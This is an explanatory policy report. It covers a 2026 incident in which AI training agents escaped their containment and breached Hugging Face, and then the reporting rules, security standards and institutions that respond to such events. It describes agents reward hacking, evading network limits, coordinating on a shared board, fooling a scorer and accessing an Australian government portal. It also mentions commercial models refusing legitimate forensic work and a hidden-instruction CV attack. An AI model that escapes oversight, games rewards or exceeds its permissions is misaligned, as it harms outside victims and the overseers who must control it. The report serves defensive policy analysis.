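Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how a language model that sorts security alerts helped to flag it. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. It didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it. This first account mentions internal datasets and several credentials but not the private code that OpenAI later listed. Such differences between an early disclosure and a finished investigation are normal.

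One part of the response was new. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

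On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, and about five and a half hours later responders began to stop the tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. That match linked the two investigations. OpenAI published the news the next day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

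Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Alabama's attorney general still sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI could end the attack because the models were running on its own computers. Some people fear that a future model would copy itself elsewhere before it could be stopped. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance of this for Anthropic's most capable models, because they need specialised machines that exist only in data centres (Johnson 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). His argument is weaker for smaller models, which run on much cheaper equipment.

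### A familiar failure of isolation

Many security engineers see little in this incident that is specific to AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a major operational failure. OpenAI put each agent in its own container but connected them all to a shared service with internet access. The agents could create the message board without an exploit because OpenAI had given them permission to write to the same place. Designers of web browsers and other modern sandboxes assume that an intruder will eventually get out, so they add more barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. In Horatau's view, OpenAI trained a model to find vulnerabilities, told it to be persistent, and then relied on a sandbox that wasn't built to hold hostile code.

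Other specialists agree that known measures can control such agents. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official whom Johnson interviewed, lists monitoring their activity, restricting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour, and accepts that these will mean losing some speed and capability.

OpenAI accepts much of this criticism but also traces the problem to training, where its models had learned to get round obstacles. In one task, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This is *reward hacking*, earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the main model's training runs. The longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they also were to join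 the message board.

OpenAI's plan includes remedies of both kinds.

| What went wrong | Security remedy | Training remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents could communicate | Isolate, restrict or replace shared services | Train agents to resist messages from unofficial channels |
| Agents reached the internet | Two independent network barriers and a short list of approved destinations | Detect and discourage attempts to get round limits |
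| Agents cheated when they were stuck | Monitor their written reasoning for signs of cheating | Reduce the rewards for exploiting graders and tools |
| Staff let a suspicious run continue | Pause a run unless staff can rule out a problem within 30 minutes | None |

OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But a tool had already alerted staff on 27 June, and they let the run continue. The 30-minute rule is at least as important as the new monitoring, because it changes what happens when staff are unsure.

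Better isolation might have been enough to protect Hugging Face. If OpenAI had given each agent a fixed set of packages on a machine with no outside connection, the agents would have had no shared service to exploit, although some research would have become slower or impossible. Patching was not enough, since the agents found another way out within two days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

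Better training alone would probably not have been enough. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of trying to break out, the chance that at least one would try would be about 86 per cent (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). An agent that succeeded could then tell the others how to do it.

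Developers have to rely more on the model itself when an agent needs the internet for its work, as the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal probably did. Network rules can restrict which sites such an agent visits, but the model also has to stop at a page it has no permission to open.

### The US guidance of October 2026

In October 2026, the US government's CAISSI (part of NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It lists ten voluntary practices on handling such incidents, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI and does not imply that a system surpasses people.

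The guidance introduces the *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that break the operator's rules or security measures. An agent that follows a prompt injection is not the primary cause of a control incident, because an attacker instructed it. A cyber security incident targets someone's information or computer system, while a control incident originates from an AI system, so one event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was. An agent could also cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine without permission.

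By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident by 26 May, when its agents got round the limits on internet access. That was more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face. The definition does not require harm to an outsider, so it gives staff a reason to act before any occurs.

Most of the technical advice is standard, such as least privilege, lists of approved network destinations and a way to shut down harmful activity quickly. Of the ten controls under the first practice, eight refer to specific parts of NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and one to NIST's guide to incident response. The tenth, telling agents the limits of their task, has no such reference. But more is new than these references suggest, because several familiar controls have a new purpose.

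| Advice | Established practice | What changes with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Give each account only what it needs | Nothing in principle |
| Restrict communication | Divide a network into sections | Agents may cooperate without anyone having planned it |
| Prevent copying of weights | Keep thieves away from valuable files | The model may be the one that copies them |
| Score the severity of incidents | Rank incidents by the damage they do | Staff also have to score near-misses and forbidden actions that did no damage |
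| Test the controls | Let a red team attack them | An AI red team may itself stray, so people should keep it away from critical systems |

The agencies say the problem is new because agents act on their own and may behave differently each time. Developers whose agents break out therefore need to extend their incident response. The familiar steps still make sense, but recovery now includes deciding whether to run the same model again. One of the ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI did not do this well enough on 7 July.

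*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) also reports recommendations that outside auditors assess the controls and that senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Critics asked why AI companies turn to small research groups such as METR instead of established incident response firms. OpenAI used both kinds of organization, since it also hired the security company CrowdStrike. The two have different skills. A response firm can trace which machines an intruder reached, while Wijk and colleagues examined why the agents joined in.

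Even less changes for potential victims. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 30 November, describes many incidents in which attackers used AI agents against US public bodies and critical infrastructure. The agents used known techniques on known kinds of vulnerability, but they worked faster and against more targets. CISA therefore recommends familiar measures, such as patching quickly, strengthening logins and exposing fewer systems to the internet.

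### Who has to be told, and how fast

Suppose a similar breach happened in December 2026, and all the companies involved did business in both the US and the EU. The developer of the agents, the company they broke into, and the maker of any software they exploited might each have something to report. The deadlines generally run from when the company becomes aware of the problem or makes a formal judgement about it.

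| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Would it cover this breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of a digital product, to national and EU cyber authorities | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix | Probably, for exploited flaws in the product |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators of important services, to national authorities | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report within a month | If the victim is a covered operator and the incident is significant |
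| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for personal data, to its regulator | 72 hours | Only if the breach puts people's data at risk |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Uncertain |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the most capable models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Uncertain |
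| US securities rules | Listed companies, to investors | Four business days after judging the incident material | Only if a listed company suffers a material incident |
| US state data breach laws | Organisations that hold personal data, to the people affected | Varies by state | Only if the intruder obtained personal data |

The Cyber Resilience Act has the clearest deadline, but its reporting duty began only on 11 September 2026. Even if the duty had applied in July, it would have done little for Hugging Face. OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July, so JFrog's early warning would have been due by 7 July, four days before the breach. But the warning would have described a flaw in a package service, and Hugging Face would not have learned from it that a group of agents was searching for a way in.

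The Act also defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. The wording shows that legislators had human attackers in mind, and a lawyer could argue that an agent nobody instructed to attack is not malicious. A company would be unwise to rely on that argument, since the flaw is just as dangerous to other users.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives them five days to report a serious cyber security breach. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as deaths, disrupted critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so stolen code may not qualify. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model that did most of the damage was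 not on the market, although GPT-5.6 Sol was.

California's law has a similar gap. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has become real. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to fool the scorer might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that they didn't show a large enough increase in that risk.

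A 2022 US federal law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a major cyber incident, but the duty depends on a detailed rule from CISA. AI developers have no general federal duty to report what their agents do. In November, President Trump's AI task force discussed progress towards national standards for such reports, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

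OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it linked its agents to the breach, and told the public a day later, which was faster than any of these rules would have required. But it made that link nine days after the breach, and a deadline that starts on discovery can't shorten that delay.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September, by Novaknown's count 84 days later. If the five-day limit in the EU's voluntary code had applied from the day of access, OpenAI would have missed it by 79 days.

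Probably none of the rules in the table would have applied. The Australian government could not report a breach it didn't know about. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and file names, which falls well short of a serious incident under the AI Act or a critical one in California. The US and EU rules also direct developers to report to a regulator who may not be in the victim's country, so a report to California's emergency office would not by itself have informed the Australian government.

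A rule for such cases would have to require the developer to tell the victim directly, even if the damage seems small. Often only the developer knows that an agent was responsible, and the victim is better placed to judge the harm. Earlier notice would have given Australian investigators fresher logs to determine whether the agent had written files to a server.

The October guidance recommends roughly this. Its reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. But the guidance is voluntary and appeared after the Medicare breach had come to light.

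Notification also depends on developers looking for incidents. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely reviews its agents' activity has less to report than a careful competitor. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and hacked real systems in 2026, and researchers at some AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, according to Johnson. Constantin writes that AI companies often disclosed their cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

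### The US information-sharing law

Companies also share information about attacks voluntarily. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects companies that exchange technical details of threats with one another and the government. Without this protection, a company that passed on an intruder's network addresses might worry about breaking surveillance law or being sued.

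Congress has not renewed the Act for the long term. A stopgap spending bill in September extended it only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

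On 8 December, the House of Representatives introduced another stopgap bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again. The Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years, although the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Paul will lose the committee chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

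Even if renewed permanently, the Act would fill only part of the gap in reporting. It protects companies that choose to share information, but it doesn't require OpenAI or anyone else to tell a victim. It covers the technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses and programs an intruder used, but probably not how OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, which is what another AI developer would most need to know.

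## Writing security requirements for AI

Security requirements set out in advance what an organisation has to do, so that customers, auditors and regulators can check whether it has done it. Requirements for AI can be added to the cyber security standards that organisations already follow or written as a separate set. The US standards body NIST is taking the first approach, and the British government and ETSI, a European standards body, have taken the second.

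### Adding AI to existing standards

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes, such as knowing what software an organisation runs and being able to recover from an attack. The Cyber AI Profile, the draft that divides the field into "Secure", "Defend" and "Thwart", goes through these outcomes and describes how AI changes them. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the profile will look familiar to organisations that already use the Framework. This familiarity is the main attraction of the approach, because a company with a software inventory can add its models to it instead of starting a second one.

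Megas and colleagues published the draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

The Framework lets organisations decide how to reach each outcome. NIST's SP 800-53 is a much more detailed catalogue of security measures, called controls, which US federal agencies must use. An *overlay* adapts the catalogue to a particular situation by selecting extra controls, filling in blanks or adding explanations. NIST plans overlays for organisations that use generative AI, predictive AI, single agents or groups of agents, and for AI developers.

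In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. One of its two examples is a system that scans job applicants' CVs, predicts who will succeed and does the first round of screening. The employer then updates the model with the results of interviews and hires. The outline adapts control RA-05, on scanning for vulnerabilities, as follows.

| | RA-05 in the catalogue | RA-05 with the draft overlay |
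|---|---|---|
| How often to scan | A blank that each organisation fills in | When the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
| What to scan | The system and its applications | Also machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries, changing computing resources and model files |

The new timing makes sense because retraining can change a model's weaknesses. But scanners mostly look for known flaws in software. If someone has poisoned the training data, a scan after retraining may show that every library is up to date and still miss the poisoning. Another control in the outline comes closer to testing the model itself. Under this control, organisations may not deploy a model until it meets their own quality measures, which can include resistance to known attacks.

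The outline's 11 sample controls add explanation to existing requirements without changing them, though RA-05 also fills in a blank. The overlay would still create work, because six of the 11 are not in the set of controls that NIST assumes an organisation already has. Some of the explanations are also useful. The one on least privilege suggests giving each training process and monitoring agent its own account, which OpenAI at first failed to do for many of the agents that later broke into Hugging Face. But an auditor can enforce a requirement more easily than an explanation, and NIST has asked reviewers whether it should write new controls.

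One explanation recommends checking inputs for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. This could catch a database command hidden in a CV. But if a language model reads the CVs, an applicant can add a sentence in white text asking for the top score, which the check would miss because it contains no system command. NIST plans to cover language models in a separate overlay, where this advice would be much less useful.

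The overlays are behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

### Separate requirements for AI

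The British government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in 2025. ETSI developed it into a technical specification that April and a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on guidelines from the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA.

ETSI (2025) divided the 13 principles in the April specification into 72 more detailed ones. The December standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), keeps the 13 principles and covers an AI system from design to disposal. It assigns duties to developers, the operators who put AI into use, and whoever controls the data. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

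Some of its provisions deal with problems that a general cyber security standard would probably miss:

- Developers shall record where they got public training data, because people usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.
- Developers who cannot remove a threat shall tell operators about it, and operators shall tell users.
- Developers and operators shall repeat the evaluations of any released model that they intend to use.
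- Developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

The duty to pass on unresolved threats is especially useful for prompt injection, which nobody can fully fix. Many of the other provisions are ordinary security practice, such as keeping an inventory, limiting access and planning for incidents, but they are still worth writing down because companies don't always follow them. For example, the standard requires a published policy on reporting vulnerabilities, and many of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no apparent way to report a flaw.

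The European standard described in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* defines AI security as a subset of cyber security. It adds AI to an organisation's existing security training and calls for AI risk assessments to follow existing software development processes. The article describes the standard as treating AI as a distinct category of technology, but the standard keeps AI closer to cyber security than that suggests. A company could give the whole document to its cyber security team, provided the team included people who understood models.

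Writing separate requirements has been faster. ETSI finished its standard within a year of the British code, while NIST has not yet published a full draft of its first overlay. ETSI's standard is also easier for a small AI company to start with, because NIST's overlays are meant for organisations that already have many ordinary controls in place.

Short principles leave many details unspecified. ETSI's standard requires developers to test every model before release, but it sets no number of attempts or pass mark, and it recommends independent testers without requiring them. ETSI's companion document on checking compliance can supply some of this detail.

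National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. Following the standard may help a company prepare for EU law, but it may not count as legal proof of compliance.

### How EU law joins the two approaches

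The EU has a law on AI and a law on the cyber security of products. The AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires such systems to be accurate, robust (able to keep working despite errors and unexpected conditions) and secure. In a presentation on the Act, the EU's AI Office (2025) lists preventing data manipulation and resisting adversarial attacks among the duties.

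The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products in general. When a product is also a high-risk AI system, Article 12 of the Act lets its maker use compliance with this law to meet the cyber security part of Article 15. Prighter's *High-risk AI systems* reproduces the conditions:

1. The product meets the Act's security requirements for products.
2. The maker's processes, such as those for handling vulnerabilities, meet the Act's requirements for processes.
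3. The maker's EU declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Under the third condition, a maker cannot secure the servers but ignore the model. The European Commission's *Recital 77*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, says that the maker's risk assessment should also consider attempts to interfere with the AI system itself. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but creates no duty by itself. Still, this one would make it hard to defend an assessment that left out poisoned data.

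The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks this arrangement gives technical content to "cybersecurity", a term the AI Act had left open. The arrangement does not cover accuracy and robustness, which makers still have to demonstrate under the AI Act.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, copied the Article 12 rule into the AI Act so that more people would notice it. It also postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

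Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. A maker of hiring software therefore has to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act nine days earlier, and would be wise to prepare evidence of compliance that doesn't rely on Article 12.

| Requirements | Approach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Adds AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Draft under review |
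| NIST's overlays | Add AI to the SP 800-53 catalogue | Outline for predictive AI only |
| UK code of practice | Separate | Published, voluntary |
| EN 304 223 | Separate | Adopted as a European Standard |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Separate law for AI | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 12 | Lets product security count towards Article 15 | Applies from 11 December 2027 |

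### A system that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells a program that employers install on their own computers. It reads CVs, scores each applicant and connects to the company's servers for updates. The program is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and a high-risk system under the AI Act.

| Duty | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | Can the same evidence serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
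| Keep outsiders away from stored CVs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop people from manipulating the scores | Yes, through the risk assessment | Yes | Yes, if the assessment covers the model |
| Produce accurate and consistent scores | No | Yes | No |
| Use suitable training data and check it for bias | No | Yes | No |
| Let a person oversee the system | No | Yes | No |

According to Taylor Wessing, the AI Act's procedure applies to products under both laws, so the company does not need two separate assessments. For hiring software, that procedure is a self-assessment, in which the company examines its own model and signs its own declaration. Of the uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems such as facial recognition currently involve an outside assessor.

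A cyber security assessment could find nothing wrong with a screener that treats applicants unfairly, if nobody has attacked the system, the passwords are safe and the libraries are up to date. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the screener judges 95 per cent of the men correctly but only 50 per cent of the women. It is right about 905 of the 1,000 applicants. That overall accuracy of 90.5 per cent looks good, so someone has to check the results for each group to find the problem.

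The result changes if the company offers the screener only as a website, even though applicants face the same risks. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products and the remote data processing they rely on, so it probably would not apply to a service that employers open in a browser. The company would still have to meet Article 15, but it would have to show directly that it does.

If the company lawfully sells the screener before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to that type of screener only if the company later changes its design significantly. Since this company keeps updating its model, it will have to decide which updates count as significant changes, and it has a commercial reason to decide that none do.

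### Duplicate audits and gaps

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) calls the EU's existing cyber security laws a "solid framework" if organisations implement them effectively. That is difficult when several laws require evidence of the same thing. A large employer that uses the screener may have to show who can read the CVs under data protection law and again under the NIS2 Directive on important services, while the screener's maker answers similar questions under the two product laws. Without an agreed way to reuse evidence, staff can end up describing the same password rules in four formats.

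*On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) is an opinion from an advisory group to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. To reduce duplication, it recommends that ENISA help build a grid that matches common aspects of AI security to the requirements of each law. It also recommends standard terms across the EU and a simple worksheet for small firms, which often have no formal way of managing risk. These proposals seem sensible, but the opinion does not bind ENISA, and it does not estimate how much duplication costs or how much a grid would save.

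The Omnibus adopts some similar ideas. The Commission must ask for technical standards that help a company comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. It must also specify where another product law that protects people at least as well can apply in place of AI Act duties. For machinery, the Omnibus moves most of the AI requirements into the machinery law itself. These changes do not settle every overlap between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. MLex's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* reports that people drafting guidance on the two laws had listed questions about scope, definitions, overlapping duties and assessments.

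Removing duplicate rules does not help with risks that no rule covers. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) looks for such gaps. It uses published research and official guidance to identify ten ways in which AI can undermine cyber security management in public bodies, then rates how well five frameworks deal with each. Three are for cyber security or IT management in general, and two are for AI.

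Only six of the 50 ratings were "full", while 23 were "partial" and 21 were "none". NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the international security standard ISO 27001 fully covered risks from suppliers but did not cover AI decisions that nobody can explain. The two AI frameworks fully covered such decisions but only partly covered supplier risks. This suggests that an organisation that uses only security frameworks or only AI frameworks will miss something the other kind covers.

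All five got "none" for *shadow AI*, employees' use of AI tools their organisation has not approved. A recruiter might paste CVs into a personal chatbot account because it is quicker than using the official screener. The screener may have passed every assessment, but the applicants' data has gone to a different company. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by UpGuard, a security company, in which more than 80 per cent of workers used unapproved AI tools.

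The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, made without interviews or case studies, and the researchers acknowledge that organisations using additional guidance may do better than the ratings imply. Some of the judgements also look doubtful. ISO 27001 has a general control on the acceptable use of information, which arguably deserves a "partial" for shadow AI. The paper lists the four functions of NIST's AI framework and then credits the framework with a fifth, "Explain". It concludes that no framework addresses unclear responsibility for AI, although its table gives all five a "partial" on that point. The study is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a set of requirements than as a measure of how good the frameworks are.

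### Compliance that does not test the model

A company can satisfy many security requirements without anyone testing its model by attacking it. It can scan its libraries, document its training data, train its staff and sign a self-assessment. If a requirement is only to "test for adversarial attacks", a company might pass by trying a single malicious CV that fails to fool its CV-screening model.

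A better requirement would specify the attack, the number of attempts, the pass mark and when to repeat the test. For the screener, the requirement could be that after every model update, testers who know its defences submit 300 CVs with hidden instructions, and that none raises an applicant's score. Submitting 300 would probably expose an attack that works only 1 per cent of the time. The testers would need to write new attacks for each update.

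This test would fit either approach. NIST could put it in an overlay, ETSI could add it to its guidance on checking compliance, and a maker could cite the results in its EU declaration. It would cost more than a scan, so it makes most sense for systems that affect people's jobs, health or money. The company would still need a separate test of whether the screener is fair to honest applicants.

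## Deciding which institutions should be responsible

Most large governments have had a cyber security agency for years and have more recently set up a body for AI. They have to decide how to divide work between the two, such as checking whether organisations meet security requirements and responding when an AI agent breaks into a system. Companies with separate security and safety teams have to make the same decision on a smaller scale.

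### Three arrangements

- In a *merged body*, one agency handles both cyber security and AI. It has one director, one budget and one set of priorities.
- *Separate bodies* have their own staff, budgets and legal powers. Each passes a case on when it thinks the other should know.
- *Separate bodies with joint teams* also keep their own powers, but they lend staff to shared teams for particular tasks, such as assessing reports of flaws.

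Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company's computers. With a merged body, the company calls one agency, whose staff help remove the agent and press its developer to stop it. With separate bodies, the company calls the cyber security agency, which may take days to realise that the intruder is an AI agent and that another agency knows the developer. With a joint team, the company still calls the cyber security agency, but people from both agencies work on the case from the first day.

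A joint team works only if its members can make decisions. If they all have to ask their own agencies for permission, the team achieves little more than a weekly meeting would. A merger can also achieve less than expected, because departments within one agency can ignore each other as easily as separate agencies can.

A merger could make a cyber security agency responsible only for protecting AI systems from attack, or for AI safety as well. The second option is riskier because it makes people trained to deal with attackers responsible for harms that no attacker caused.

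### Who does what now

The US, the UK and the EU all keep the two kinds of work in separate bodies, but they connect them differently.

| | Main cyber security body | Main AI body | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | CISA | CAISSI | A White House task force, and some joint guidance |
| UK | NCSC | AI Security Institute | Joint work on incidents involving AI agents |
| EU | ENISA, with national authorities | AI Office, with national authorities | Laws that let some evidence serve both purposes |

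### The United States

CISA helps federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, defend their computers. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes CAISSI as the administration's main body for testing AI models. Developers take part voluntarily, and the tests measure what models can do but don't restrict them.

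In October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to finish, or until about mid-February. It has asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and the control and accountability of models.

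Public accounts of the task force leave out CISA. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA had already played a secondary role in the government's response to Claude Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

CISA still does some AI work. It helped write the October guidance on agents that break out of their limits. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that a presidential order makes CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. Because these tests are classified, the public accounts may understate CISA's role.

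In August, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to name AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector and have CISA lead on cyber threats. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the sector would include model weights, chips, data centres and the platforms that run models for customers. Such a designation often brings free help, including incident response and threat intelligence.

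Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who made the proposal, argue that an attack on AI could spread across several sectors because so many organisations depend on a few models. Maksimov favours CISA because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that affect more than one. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the most capable models to get this status eventually, but predicts that agencies will fight over which of them should lead.

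The proposal is mainly about protecting AI companies, so it would help a laboratory keep thieves out but do less to stop the laboratory's own AI agents from breaking into someone else's computers.

Senator Ed Markey's bill deals with that second problem. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations to examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board could subpoena witnesses and study near misses, but it would not assign legal fault. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, with Senate approval, and no more than three could come from one party.

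AI companies now decide which outsiders may investigate and on what terms. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that non-disclosure agreements prevent METR researchers from discussing parts of their work. An official board would not need the companies' permission to investigate, but it could lose its independence in other ways. An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board was part of the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed the board's members in January 2025 while they were investigating break-ins at US telephone companies.

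The bill's wording might also have excluded the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and it is unclear whether a company that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure. Such a company probably would count if the government made AI a critical infrastructure sector.

Other bills would create further bodies or powers. A bipartisan bill in November would set up a single review board for both cyber security and AI (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). A draft from Senator Warner's office (2026) includes an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board as part of a plan for testing the most capable models before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow, suspend or shut down dangerous models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026).

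If Congress passed all of these bills, a laboratory whose agent escaped could face a testing board, two investigating boards and a department able to switch off its model. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) calls for clear accountability in federal AI leadership, which these bills together would not provide.

Jay Clayton, who is the director of national intelligence, the president's "AI czar" and head of the task force, also became acting national cyber director in November. A former CISA official told Sabin (2026), in *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era*, that this could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton intends to serve as acting cyber director only until the Senate confirms a successor, and that the roles overlap. Although Clayton holds all four roles,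 the staff still work in separate agencies.

### The United Kingdom

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on cyber security and takes reports of incidents. It has also begun to advise on AI as a tool for attackers, for example in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a directorate of the science department, tests models and does research. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name and remit in February 2025. The government said the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

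The institute's work has remained broader than a cyber security agency's. It tests how well models can hack, but it has also run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. It now uses "AI security" broadly, to include dangerous uses of AI as well as attacks on AI systems.

In October 2026, the government announced that the two bodies were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers are also considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover AI systems that evade human oversight, and how organisations should report near misses.

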